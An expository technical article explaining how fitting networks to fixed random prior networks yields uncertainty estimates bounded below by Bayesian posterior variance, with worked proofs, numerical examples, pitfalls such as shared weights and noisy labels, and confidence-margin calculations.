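# Uncertainty from fitting networks to random priors: when it is guaranteed not to fall below the Bayesian posterior variance

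## How does fitting a random network measure uncertainty?

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means measuring how far off a model's prediction may be. An ordinary neural network provides no such measure. If it has learned the prices of terraced houses, it will also output a price for a lighthouse, with no sign that this estimate is less reliable. Bayesian inference solves this problem in principle. It starts with a probability distribution over the functions that might be true (the prior) and narrows it as data come in (to the posterior). The exact calculation is usually intractable for neural networks, so practitioners use approximations. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the practical ones lack a rigorous theoretical motivation.

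One of these approximations starts with a network whose random weights are never trained. A second network is trained to copy the first one's outputs on the training inputs, and the size of its copying error at a new input can serve as a measure of uncertainty. A small error suggests that the training inputs were enough to determine the first network's output there, and a large error suggests that they weren't. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2020) proves that, on average over random networks drawn from a suitable distribution, this error is never below the posterior variance of a Bayesian who uses that distribution as the prior.

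### Epistemic uncertainty and aleatoric noise

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data could remove it. Aleatoric noise is randomness in the observations themselves, and its variance, σ²_A, does not depend on the number of observations.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a coin to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from the randomness of outcomes. It plots two distributions after n heads and n tails. As n grows, beliefs about the coin's bias narrow around one half, while the distribution of tosses settles at half heads and half tails. Someone who has watched a million tosses has almost no epistemic uncertainty left about the coin but still can't predict the next toss.

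*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, by Malinin and Gales (2018), points out in its opening lines that the right response to uncertainty depends on its kind. Asking an expert or gathering more examples can help when the uncertainty is epistemic, but an expert can't help predict the toss of a fair coin.

A model's prediction error can be high for reasons other than epistemic uncertainty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of a high error: few similar training examples, a target that is itself random, a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and an optimiser that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is epistemic uncertainty in the sense above. The paper's standard example of the problem is the "noisy TV". An agent rewarded for failing to predict what it will observe next can end up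 in front of a screen of static, where its predictions always fail even though there is nothing to learn.

A random network with frozen weights is a cleaner target because its output is a fixed, noise-free function of its input, and a second network with the same architecture can in principle match it. The remaining error comes from imperfect optimisation and from a shortage of data, and only the second is what we want to measure.

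### The Bayesian yardstick

Proving anything about an uncertainty estimate requires a correct answer to compare it with, and Ciosek and colleagues took theirs from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. It has a mean function (zero here, for simplicity) and a covariance function k(x, x′), which sets how closely the values at x and x′ vary together. Functions drawn from a GP are typically smooth and slow to turn when k falls off slowly with distance, and wiggle more when it falls off fast.

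Suppose someone observes labels y at training inputs X, each label being the function's value plus noise of variance σ²_A. The posterior for the function's value at a test input x* is again Gaussian, with mean

μ_Xy(x*) = k(x*, X) [k(X, X) + σ²_A I]⁻¹ y

and variance

σ²_X(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) [k(X, X) + σ²_A I]⁻¹ k(X, x*).

Here k(X, X) is the matrix of covariances among the training inputs, k(x*, X) is the row of covariances between the test input and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. Zanger and colleagues give the noise-free version, which drops the σ²_A term. The variance formula takes the prior variance at x* and subtracts the part that the training inputs account for.

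With a single training point, the posterior variance can be computed by hand. If the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the covariance between the training input and the test input is 0.8, the posterior variance at the test input is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 without noise. Noise of variance 0.25 makes the observation less informative and raises the posterior variance to 1 − 0.64/1.25, or about 0.49. If the test input is so far away that the covariance is zero, the posterior variance equals the prior variance of 1.

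The label affects the posterior mean but not the variance. In the noise-free case, a label of 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.8 and a label of 10 gives a posterior mean of 8, but the variance is 0.36 both times. This is why the mean has the subscript Xy and the variance has only X. It is a special property of Gaussians and a slightly unsettling one, since a label of 10 is ten standard deviations out under this prior and would make most people doubt the prior, yet the variance formula does not take this into account.

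It is reasonable to estimate uncertainty by copying a random network because the width of the posterior doesn't depend on the labels, so any labels will do for estimating it, including invented ones. Invented labels have a great advantage over real ones. If they come from a function we sampled ourselves, we can compute the right answer at every input, including the test input.

A neural network with random weights is also a random function. As its layers widen, its distribution approaches a Gaussian process (GP) (Lee et al., 2018, cited by Zanger et al.). The covariance function of that limit is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, written κ. Initialising a wide network is therefore roughly the same as drawing a function from a GP prior.

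Computing the variance formula directly, without networks, means inverting a matrix, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of training points. Going from a thousand points to a hundred thousand multiplies the work by a million, while training a network on a hundred thousand points is routine.

### The algorithm

The procedure of Ciosek and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Draw B networks f_1, …, f_B with random weights. These are the prior networks, and their weights never change.
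2. Run each prior network on the training inputs X and keep its outputs f_i(X) as labels. The real labels y play no part.
3. For each prior network, train a predictor h_i on those inputs and outputs, by ordinary supervised learning with squared error.
4. At a new input x*, run both networks of each pair and take the squared distance between f_i(x*) and h_i(x*).

(The name "prior network" invites a confusion. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* it means a trained classifier whose outputs describe a distribution over possible predictions. Here it means a network that nobody trains at all.)

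Every network has M outputs, and B counts the independent pairs of prior and predictor, which the paper calls "bootstraps". The central quantity is the squared error averaged over outputs and pairs:

σ̂²_μ(x*) = (1/B) Σ_i (1/M) ‖f_i(x*) − h_i(x*)‖².

An average over a handful of pairs is itself a shaky number. Two curves that disagree over a whole region can still cross somewhere inside it, and at the crossing the error of that pair is zero by luck. So the algorithm also measures how much the pairs differ among themselves, by the standard deviation of their errors:

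v̂_σ(x*) = √( (1/B) Σ_i [ σ̂²_μ(x*) − (1/M) ‖f_i(x*) − h_i(x*)‖² ]² ).

The final estimate puts these together:

σ̂²(x*) = max(0, σ̂²_μ(x*) + β v̂_σ(x*) − σ²_A).

The user chooses the weight β. A larger β adds a larger safety margin wherever the pairs give different uncertainty estimates. The formula subtracts the aleatoric variance σ²_A to measure only epistemic uncertainty (when that subtraction is safe is a separate question), and takes the maximum with zero to keep the result from going negative.

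Suppose, for example, that three pairs have errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at some input. The average is 0.5 and the spread is √0.06, or about 0.245. With σ²_A = 0.1, the estimate is about 0.5 + 0.245 − 0.1 = 0.645 if β = 1, and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if β = 0. Training only one of these pairs would give an error of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with no spread from which to judge how typical that error was.

The prediction the user wants comes from a separate network, which learns the real labels y in the usual way. An engineer can therefore add the uncertainty estimate to an existing model without changing the model. Ciosek and colleagues say the scheme works with any deep architecture and with standard training pipelines. However, σ̂²(x*) does not depend on how well the prediction network learned its task, so it stays the same even if that network trained badly and its predictions are worse.

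The paper opens with a one-dimensional example. It uses five prior networks, the networks have two layers of 128 units, and the 20 training points all lie on one side of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Near the training points, each predictor learns to match its prior, so the errors are small and the uncertainty band stays close to the predicted curve. On the other side, the predictors have no data to fit, so they differ from their priors by amounts that vary between pairs, and the band widens. The prediction network's curve alone doesn't indicate which half is more reliable, but the band does. The example illustrates what the method is supposed to do, but it is weak evidence that the method does the same on photographs.

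### Where the idea came from

Osband and colleagues were working on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They criticized a common way to estimate uncertainty, which is to train several networks (an ensemble) on the same data and measure how much they disagree. If an agent has received a reward of zero at every step so far, all its networks may learn to output zero everywhere, including for places it has never visited. The networks then no longer disagree, so the agent has no reason to explore those places.

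One method adds a second network with fixed random weights to each trainable network in an ensemble, and trains each sum to fit the data. The sums agree where there are data, but elsewhere the random networks still affect them, so the ensemble's predictions stay diverse.

For Bayesian linear regression, where the function is a weighted sum of the inputs and the weights have a Gaussian prior, the paper proves that the method gives exact samples from the posterior. The method adds Gaussian noise to the labels, draws one set of weights from the prior, and fits a correction to those weights by least squares with a penalty on the correction's size. The drawn weights plus the correction are the posterior sample. The paper calls the linear case a "sanity check" and relies on experiments for deep networks, where it has no such theorem. In one family of tasks, an agent had to make N correct moves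 in a row, each with a small penalty, before it met any reward, so an agent exploring at random would need on the order of 2^N episodes. The paper compared three kinds of ensemble on problems up to N = 60, and only the kind with added random networks scaled to the large problems.

Burda and colleagues then published random network distillation (RND), which trains a predictor to copy a fixed random network and gives a game-playing agent a bonus wherever the predictor's error is high. They noticed that if all the labels in the earlier scheme of Osband and colleagues are zero, the trainable network must cancel the random one at every training input, which is the same as copying it, up to a sign. Each output of the RND networks can therefore be seen as a member of an ensemble trained to predict the constant zero, and the copying error estimates how much that ensemble's predictions vary.

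This account of what the error measures assumes that the ensemble is unbiased and that such ensembles approximate the posterior for deep networks, although this had been proved only for linear models. Burda and colleagues wrote only that the error "could be seen as" a quantification of uncertainty. Their bonus worked in practice, and their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier agents without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half.

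The 2020 proof formally connected fitting random networks to the posterior, but it didn't settle that connection for RND as people use it. Six years later, Zanger and colleagues still described the theoretical understanding of RND's uncertainty estimates as blurry.

### Deciding when to ask

An exploring agent can use an uncertainty estimate to seek out states where its uncertainty is high. A system can also use the estimate to decide when it should not act alone. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) does this for video-game characters that learn by imitating a human player. For example, while a learned policy drives a car, a predictor and a fixed random network both process the current state of the game. When the squared error between their outputs exceeds a threshold λ, the human takes control. The policy resumes driving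 once the error has stayed at or below λ for a set number of steps. The system then adds the human's actions to the training data and trains both the policy and the predictor again on the larger set.

Some earlier methods decided when to call the human by comparing the policy's action with the human's, so the human had to supply an action at every step, even while the car was driving well. The error against a random network can be computed from the state alone, without the human's actions as labels, which saves the human hours of work.

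With a threshold like this, underestimating uncertainty is much worse than overestimating it. If the estimate is too high, the car calls the human unnecessarily, but if it is too low, the car keeps driving through a stretch of track that its training never covered and may crash without warning.

If an uncertainty estimate is guaranteed not to be too low, it can prevent the more harmful error, which is acting alone when the posterior variance is high. Suppose that σ̂²(x*) ≥ σ²_X(x*) at every input, and that the system acts alone only where σ̂²(x*) ≤ λ. Then σ²_X(x*) ≤ λ wherever it acts alone, so a Bayesian with the same prior and threshold would have allowed all of those decisions. An estimate that errs in both directions doesn't support this inference, even if its errors are small on average, because the inputs that fall below the threshold will tend to be those where the estimate is too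 low.

It is easy to guarantee that an estimate is never too low. An estimate of one million at every input would meet that guarantee for any sensible prior, but a system that used it would ask for help at every step. Ciosek and colleagues therefore also prove concentration, meaning that the estimate goes to zero as data accumulate. A useful estimate needs both properties, although making the estimate larger to satisfy the first makes the second harder to satisfy.

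The argument about λ also relied on more than the theorem guarantees. Being at least as cautious as a Bayesian with a particular prior may not be cautious enough if the real task looks nothing like a draw from that prior. And the inequality holds for an average over random draws of the prior network, while a deployed system uses one particular draw, or perhaps five.

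## Why can the expected error not fall below the posterior variance?

The predictor must estimate the prior network's output at a new input using only that network's outputs at the training inputs. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean under the correct prior, and its expected squared error is the posterior variance. The expected squared error of any predictor using the same outputs can therefore equal the posterior variance but not fall below it.

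Ciosek and colleagues prove this in two steps. Lemma 1 applies to almost any prior and gives a bound that holds on average over datasets. Proposition 1 assumes a Gaussian process prior, which makes the bound hold for the particular dataset observed.

### Lemma 1

We consider one prior network f with a single output and one predictor h, with the training inputs X and a test input x* fixed. We draw f from the prior, train h on the outputs f(X), and record the squared error at x*. We write E for the average over draws of f. We assume for now that the same outputs f(X) always produce the same predictor.

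Let m and v be the posterior mean and variance of f(x*) given f(X). In general, both depend on the values f(X).

1. Sort the draws of f into groups that share the same outputs on the training inputs. Averaging within each group and then across groups gives the overall average: E[(f(x*) − h(x*))²] = E[ E[(f(x*) − h(x*))² | f(X)] ].
2. Insert m and expand the square: (f(x*) − h(x*))² = (f(x*) − m)² + 2(f(x*) − m)(m − h(x*)) + (m − h(x*))².
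3. Average each piece within a group. The average of (f(x*) − m)² is v, by the definition of variance. In the cross term, m − h(x*) is constant within the group, and f(x*) − m averages to zero because m is the group's average of f(x*). The cross term therefore vanishes. The piece (m − h(x*))² is constant within the group and stays as it is.
4. Average across groups:

E[(f(x*) − h(x*))²] = E[v] + E[(m − h(x*))²].

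The expected error is the average posterior variance, E[v], plus the expected squared distance between the predictor and the posterior mean. The squared distance can't be negative, so the expected error is at least E[v]. This is Lemma 1.

The algorithm's central quantity, σ̂²_μ(x*), averages such errors over M outputs and B pairs. The errors all have the same expected value, so their average also has that expected value, even if they are not independent. The bound applies only to σ̂²_μ(x*), before the algorithm adds its safety margin or subtracts σ²_A.

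### Proposition 1

Someone using the method has one dataset with real labels y and wants to know how uncertain a Bayesian would be after seeing those labels. Lemma 1 alone does not give that uncertainty, because E[v] averages the posterior variances that datasets with invented labels would produce.

This bound is amortized conservative, meaning that the expected squared error is at least the posterior variance averaged over datasets drawn from the prior. Suppose half of those datasets give a posterior variance of 0.1 and the other half give 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the bound requires an expected error of at least 0.5. If the real dataset is one with a posterior variance of 0.9, an estimate of 0.5 satisfies the bound but is still much too low.

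The expected squared error of a strictly conservative estimate is at least the posterior variance for the given training inputs, whatever the labels. The argument about deciding when to ask for help requires this property because a system has to act on the dataset it has.

Gaussianity enters the proof at one step. A GP's posterior variance does not depend on the labels, so v has the same value in every group and E[v] is simply σ²_X(x*). The equation from Lemma 1 becomes

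E[(f(x*) − h(x*))²] = σ²_X(x*) + E[(m − h(x*))²] ≥ σ²_X(x*).

This result, Proposition 1, holds for the real labels as well as the invented ones, though without Gaussianity only the amortized version is certain. The expected error exceeds the posterior variance by E[(m − h(x*))²], the expected squared difference between the predictor's output and the posterior mean. The two are therefore equal exactly when the predictor outputs the posterior mean, apart from cases of probability zero.

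Ciosek and colleagues write in their abstract that the estimates "never underestimate" the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian, but Proposition 1 supports this only for the expected value of the estimates.

The bound also holds only for a Bayesian with a particular prior. Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe the 2020 result as an upper bound on a posterior for one kernel, the kernel of the prior that network initialisation samples from. For wide networks this is the NNGP kernel κ. A Bayesian who starts from a different kernel has a different posterior variance, which Proposition 1 does not bound.

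### An example with one training point

In the small case from the previous section, the prior variance is 1 everywhere, there is one noise-free training point, and the function's values at the training and test points have a correlation of 0.8. We write a for the prior network's output at the training point and b for its output at the test point. The posterior mean of b is 0.8a and the posterior variance is 0.36.

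Suppose the predictor outputs the training value a at the test point. Its expected squared error is E[(b − a)²] = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.40. The decomposition gives the same number. The predictor differs from the posterior mean by 0.2a, which has an expected square of 0.04, and adding the posterior variance gives 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.

| Predictor's output at the test point | Expected squared error | Excess over 0.36 |
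|---|---|---|
| 0.8a (the posterior mean) | 0.36 | 0 |
| a (copies the training value) | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0, whatever a is | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| −a | 3.60 | 3.24 |

These predictors need not be neural networks. The proof assumes nothing about how h was obtained, so h can be a nearest-neighbour rule, a lookup table, or a network whose training stopped after three steps. A bad predictor adds to the excess, which raises the estimate, so the bound still holds, but the estimate can be much too high. For example, the predictor that always outputs zero has an expected error of 1.00 even at the training point, where the posterior variance is zero.

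The excess also depends on the test point. If the correlation is ρ instead of 0.8, the copying predictor has an expected error of 2 − 2ρ and an excess of (1 − ρ)². The excess is negligible close to the training point. At a test point with zero correlation, the error is 2.00 while the posterior variance is 1.00, so copying does worse there than ignoring the data. The expected error at an input therefore depends on how the predictor uses the data as well as on the shortage of data.

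### The best possible guess

The lower bound in Lemma 1 is called the Bayes risk in decision theory. It is the smallest expected loss that any rule for guessing an unknown quantity from given observations can achieve. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) defines it for general loss functions. Here the unknown quantity is f(x*), the observations are f(X), and the loss is the squared error. The posterior mean achieves the minimum, which is E[v]. A trained predictor is also a rule for guessing f(x*) from f(X), so its expected loss can't be below the Bayes risk.

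Xu and Raginsky prove that if observations U contain no information about the unknown quantity beyond what observations V contain, then the Bayes risk with U is at least as large as with V. In their proof, someone who has V can generate a fake U with the right distribution, apply the best rule for U to it, and do exactly as well as someone who has the real U.

More information can therefore reduce this lower bound but never raise it. Randomness unrelated to the unknown quantity doesn't reduce it, because anyone making the prediction could generate such randomness themselves.

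Xu and Raginsky also consider an "omniscient" rule with direct access to the model's parameters. They call the amount by which this rule's expected loss falls below the Bayes risk the minimum excess risk, and identify it with the minimum epistemic uncertainty. (The excess in the table is different, because it measures how far an expected error lies above the posterior variance.) For a prior network, the parameters are its weights, and a predictor with access to them can compute f(x*) exactly. The omniscient rule's loss is therefore zero, and the whole posterior variance counts as epistemic uncertainty.

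### What information the predictor may use

Step 3 of the proof implicitly assumes that, among functions with the same training outputs f(X), the predictor's output h(x*) is uncorrelated with f(x*). In other words, information about the prior network may reach the predictor only through f(X). The cross term vanishes only if this assumption holds. Otherwise, it contributes −2 times the average covariance of f(x*) and h(x*) given f(X), so a positive covariance lowers the expected error, possibly below the posterior variance.

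The bound still holds when the predictor's training is random, as long as that randomness is independent of the prior network. Real training involves random initial weights and a random order of examples, so the same outputs f(X) can produce many different predictors. We therefore group the draws by both f(X) and the random choices made in training. Because those choices are independent of f, the posterior mean and variance of f(x*) stay the same, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

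Independent initialisation increases the error. Zanger and colleagues analysed very wide networks, whose changes under gradient descent follow a fixed kernel called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), written Θ. They showed that the error after training depends on the sum of two covariance functions, one for the prior network's random initial function and one for the predictor's. In the one-point example, suppose the predictor starts from its own random function, and that this function and Θ both have a correlation of 0.8 between the training and test points. Training corrects the predictor at the training point and carries 0.8 of the correction over to the test point. This leaves a random remainder from the predictor's initial function, with variance 0.36. The expected error is then 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, twice the posterior variance.

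Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues remove such a remainder by adding the network's initial output to the training labels and subtracting it from the trained network's predictions. In the example, the predictor would then output 0.8a, with no excess. However, the procedure yields the posterior mean for the NTK, Θ, rather than for the prior network's covariance, κ. If Θ had a correlation of 0.9 in the example, the predictor would output 0.9a and have an excess of 0.01.

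The error can fall below the posterior variance if the predictor has the same architecture as the prior network and starts from the same weights. The predictor then already matches every training output, so gradient descent doesn't change it, and its error is zero at every input. In the example, the error is 0 where the posterior variance is 0.36, and it would still be 0 at a test point with no correlation to the training data, where the posterior variance is 1. This can happen by accident, because programmers often fix the random seed so that they can repeat a run. If the code sets the same seed before building each network, the two networks get identical weights.

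Sharing only some layers can also let the error fall below the posterior variance. Suppose the prior network's last hidden layer has 128 units, and the predictor reads those units directly and learns only a new output layer. The prior network's output is a weighted sum of the 128 values plus a constant, so 129 training points in general position are enough to determine the weights and the constant. After that, the predictor is exact everywhere, while a Bayesian who sees only the outputs at those 129 points would generally still be uncertain elsewhere. If training also changes the shared layers, the prior network is no longer fixed, and training can reduce the error by pushing both networks towards the same constant output.

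The networks can share some parts. For instance, an engineer may give both the output of the same image encoder. If the encoder was finished before the prior network's random weights were drawn, and it stays frozen, it is just part of how the inputs are represented, and the Bayesian gets the same representation.

In a less obvious case, Zanger and colleagues build the target function from the gradients of the predictor's output at its initial weights, combined with a separate set of random numbers. The target therefore depends on the predictor's initial weights. But in the limit of infinite width, the gradients affect the target only through a kernel that is the same for every initialisation, so the initial functions of the target and predictor are independent. The resulting error then has exactly the posterior covariance given by a GP prior with kernel Θ. At finite width, the gradients'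 effect on the target varies between initialisations, and the independence is only approximate.

The person running the experiment can also cause a leak by training several predictors and keeping the one that best matches the prior network on held-out inputs. This is standard practice in machine learning, but it uses the prior network's outputs at inputs outside X. In an extreme case, one predictor outputs 0.8a + 0.6 at the test point and another outputs 0.8a − 0.6. Each alone has an expected error of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. If the experimenter looks at b and keeps whichever is closer, the expected error drops to about 0.15, less than half the posterior variance. Selecting on held-out inputs far from x* would leak much less, but for a fair comparison those inputs must be added to the Bayesian's dataset.

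Zanger and colleagues show that the outputs of an infinitely wide network are statistically independent, even though they share hidden layers. So when f has M outputs and their predictors train together, the training values of one output give no information about the others.

### Straight lines, and labels with noise

The error can be zero far from the data even without a leak. Ciosek and colleagues discuss the case where both the prior function and the predictor are linear. In one dimension, two noise-free points determine a line, so a linear predictor that fits both points matches the prior function everywhere, and the uncertainty estimate is zero at every input.

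A Bayesian with the same prior is just as certain, even though this certainty looks like the overconfidence that the method should prevent. Let f(x) = wx + c, where w and c are independent Gaussians with variance 1. At x = 10, the prior variance is 101. Observing f(0) reveals c and reduces the variance to 100. Observing f(1) as well reveals w and reduces it to zero. Proposition 1 then holds with equality, since both sides are zero. If linear functions describe the task poorly, the method and the Bayesian are both wrong because they share a poor prior.

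The proof compares the predictor with a Bayesian who sees the same labels. If those labels are the prior network's exact outputs, σ²_X(x*) in Proposition 1 has to be the noise-free posterior variance. The real labels y usually contain noise, which makes the posterior variance larger, so the expected error can fall below it. In the one-point example with noise of variance 0.25, the posterior variance is about 0.49 and the copying predictor's expected error is 0.40.

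The gap is far larger for the lines. With noise of variance 0.25 on each of the two labels, the posterior variance at x = 10 is about 28, because small label errors at 0 and 1 tilt the line, and the resulting error grows with distance. A predictor trained on the exact outputs still has zero error.

Adding noise of the same variance to the prior network's outputs before training restores the guarantee. The predictor then trains on labels as noisy as those used to compute the Bayesian posterior, and the proof applies with the noisy labels in place of f(X). In the linear case, the line through two noisy points has an expected squared error at x = 10 of 0.25 × (9² + 10²), or about 45, which is above the posterior variance of about 28.

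Regularising the predictor as if its labels were noisy does not guarantee that its expected error stays at or above the noisy posterior variance. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that penalising how far a wide network's weights move from their initial values has the same effect on its predictions as assuming noise in the labels. In the one-point example, a penalty that corresponds to noise of variance 0.25 would shrink the prediction from 0.8a to 0.64a. If the predictor is trained on the exact output a, its expected error is 0.36 + 0.16² ≈ 0.39, which is below the noisy posterior variance of 0.49. If it is trained on a label with that noise added, its expected error equals the noisy posterior variance.

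Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also obtain an upper bound on the posterior variance, without having to guess a random function. They split the amount that the data subtract from the prior variance into two nonnegative parts and let the user leave out the one that is harder to compute. In the one-point example with noise, this reduces the subtraction from about 0.51 to about 0.41, so the estimate is 0.59 instead of 0.49. In the infinite-width limit, the bound holds for every run, not just on average. However, it applies to a Bayesian whose prior kernel is the NTK, and it requires the leading singular vectors of the matrix of the network's gradients at the training inputs.

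## How many random priors are enough?

Proposition 1 bounds an average over all draws of the prior network, but a user has only B draws. If the errors in those draws happen to be small enough, the reported uncertainty falls below the posterior variance, even when every assumption of the proposition holds. A guarantee for a particular set of B networks therefore needs a safety margin and a stated probability of holding.

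### The chance that an estimate is too low

If the predictor outputs the posterior mean, the excess is zero and the error f(x*) − h(x*) is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²_X(x*). With one single-output prior network, the estimate is the square of one such error. It is below the posterior variance whenever the error is within one standard deviation of zero, which happens about 68% of the time. The estimate still equals the posterior variance on average because a few draws are far too high. About one draw in twenty gives an estimate more than four times the posterior variance.

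If the n errors are independent, n times their mean square divided by the posterior variance is a sum of n squared standard Gaussians. It therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, which gives the following probabilities.

| Independent errors | Estimate below the posterior variance | Estimate below half the posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 22% |
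| 10 | 56% | 11% |
| 512 | 51% | practically never |

Using more samples hardly reduces the chance that the estimate is too low, which approaches one half, but it does reduce the size of the shortfall. With one sample, the estimate is more likely than not to be below half the posterior variance. With 512 samples, the estimate's standard deviation is about 6% of the posterior variance, so an estimate that is too low is usually only slightly too low.

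An imperfect predictor makes underestimation rarer because its excess error raises the average estimate. In the earlier one-point example, giving the predictor its own random initial function doubled the expected error from 0.36 to 0.72. An estimate is then below the posterior variance only if it is less than half its expected value. The last column gives the chance of this, which is 52% with one sample and 11% with ten. The excess acts as an unplanned safety margin here, but its size varies from input to input.

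With a single scalar pair, the reported uncertainty is also exactly zero wherever the predictor crosses the prior, which it often does. One example is a one-dimensional GP with covariance exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the distance over which the function typically changes. Far from the data, the posterior variance is at its maximum. The posterior mean is zero there, so the error is the prior function itself, which crosses zero about once every 3ℓ on average. The estimate is very small near each crossing, and at about 8% of inputs far from the data it is less than a hundredth of the posterior variance.

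In one dimension, a second independent output almost always removes the exact zeros, because both errors would have to be zero at the same point. The uncertainty can still be close to zero where both errors are small.

### A safety margin from Chebyshev's inequality

The user needs to compute an upper confidence bound on a mean from a sample. Any non-trivial bound requires an assumption about the distribution, such as finite variance (*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan and colleagues, 2021). For example, if a squared error is 0 in 99% of draws and 100 in the other 1%, its mean is 1, but about 90% of samples of ten contain only zeros and so give no sign of the large errors.

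Ciosek and colleagues assume a bound on the variance and use Chebyshev's inequality in their Corollary 1. By this inequality, the probability that a random quantity is more than k standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k².

1. Let v_UB be an upper bound on the variance of σ̂²_μ(x*), so that its standard deviation is at most √v_UB.
2. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ and set k = 1/√δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is no more than √(v_UB/δ) below its expected value.
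3. By Proposition 1, the expected value is at least σ²_X(x*).

Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

σ̂²_μ(x*) + √(v_UB/δ) ≥ σ²_X(x*).

The printed corollary has v_UB/√δ in place of √(v_UB/δ). That can't be right in general, because the units don't match. If the outputs are in metres, σ̂²_μ is in square metres and its variance is in metres to the fourth power, so only the square root of the variance can be added to the estimate.

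The missing square root matters most when the variance is small. Suppose the posterior variance is 0.01, the excess is zero, and there is one scalar pair. The variance of the squared error is then 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. With δ = 0.05, the printed margin is about 0.0009, and the estimate plus this margin falls below the posterior variance about 66% of the time, instead of at most 5%. The corrected margin, about 0.063, is more than enough. When v_UB is above 1, the printed margin is larger than necessary, which is harmless. The mistake doesn't affect Proposition 1, but the printed formula doesn't guarantee the stated confidence level.

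### What Lemma 2 costs

The corollary requires a value for v_UB. Lemma 2 of Ciosek and colleagues gives one when the predictor's outputs lie between −U and U and there is a bound on the prior variance, which we write s².

The calculation for one squared error is short. Its variance is at most E[(f − h)⁴], where f and h stand for the two outputs at x*. Expanding the fourth power gives products of powers of f and h. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of each product by the square roots of separate averages, and for a Gaussian with variance s² the averages of f², f⁴ and f⁶ are s², 3s⁴ and 15s⁶. For B independent pairs, this gives

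v_UB = (1/B) [3s⁴ + 4√15 s³U + 6√3 s²U² + 4sU³ + U⁴].

With s² = 1, U = 1 and B = 1, the bracketed expression is about 33.9. At δ = 0.05, the corrected margin is √(33.9/0.05), or about 26.

The prior variance is 1, and the posterior variance can't exceed it. Reporting 1 at every input would therefore give a guaranteed upper bound without any training, so a margin of 26 is useless. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√B. It drops below 1 at about 680 pairs and reaches 0.1 at about 68,000, and each pair needs its own trained predictor.

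U = 1 is also a favourable choice. A standard Gaussian falls outside −1 to 1 about a third of the time, so a predictor limited to that range often can't match the prior even at the training points. Allowing outputs up to 3 raises the margin for one pair from 26 to about 81.

The figure of 68,000 pairs is so large mostly because the argument is general. The variance bound of 33.9 holds for every predictor with outputs in the allowed range, including one that outputs large values of the wrong sign. If the predictor outputs the posterior mean, the variance of the squared error is at most 2, and by Chebyshev's inequality, 4,000 pairs are enough for the same margin of 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality is itself general, because it holds for every distribution with that variance. If the errors are Gaussian, we can use their exact distribution instead, and about 520 pairs are enough.

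Replacing |h| by U directly, instead of using Cauchy–Schwarz, requires no new assumptions and lowers the bracket from 33.9 to about 19.6. The margin for one pair is then about 20, which is still too large to be useful. Stronger assumptions about the errors reduce the margin much more.

### A sharper margin for Gaussian errors

If the errors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, the chi-squared distribution gives an exact confidence bound on that variance. Let c be the δ-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate times n/c is at least the true variance of the errors. It is then also at least the posterior variance, because the error variance is the posterior variance plus any excess.

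For δ = 0.05, the factor n/c is about 2.5 with 10 samples and 1.1 with 512. With 512 scalar pairs, Lemma 2 still requires an added margin of about 1.15, which is more than the prior variance.

The factor also has the advantage of scaling with the estimate, which an added margin does not. Near the training data, where the posterior variance might be 0.001, an added margin of 0.1 would be 100 times as large, and it would keep the estimate from going to zero however much data the user collected. Multiplying by 1.1 preserves concentration, and it needs neither U nor a bound on the prior variance.

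With very few samples, however, even the exact bound is of little use. The factor is about 4.4 for five samples and about 254 for one, because a single Gaussian error is often close to zero and the factor must be large enough to correct for that.

Zanger and colleagues prove that the Gaussian assumption holds in the limit of infinite width, when gradient descent with very small steps has trained the predictor to convergence. The errors of a predictor with its own independent initialisation are then Gaussian with mean zero, and the mean squared error over the outputs follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per output. At finite width this is an approximation, and the tails may be wrong even where the average is about right. The confidence factor may then be wrong too, because it depends on the lower tail.

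### When outputs count as samples

Training 512 pairs of networks takes a lot of compute, but giving one network 512 outputs adds little. How many independent samples those outputs provide depends on how correlated their errors are.

Suppose the squared errors of any two outputs have correlation r. The variance of their average over M outputs is then the variance of a single squared error times (1 + (M − 1)r)/M, so the M outputs are worth

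M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

independent ones. If r = 0, all 512 outputs count. If r = 1, they are copies of one output and count as one. At r = 0.1 they are worth about ten, and no number of further outputs could bring the total above 1/r = 10. For jointly Gaussian errors, r is the square of the correlation between the errors themselves, so a correlation of about 0.32 between outputs is enough to reduce 512 samples to ten.

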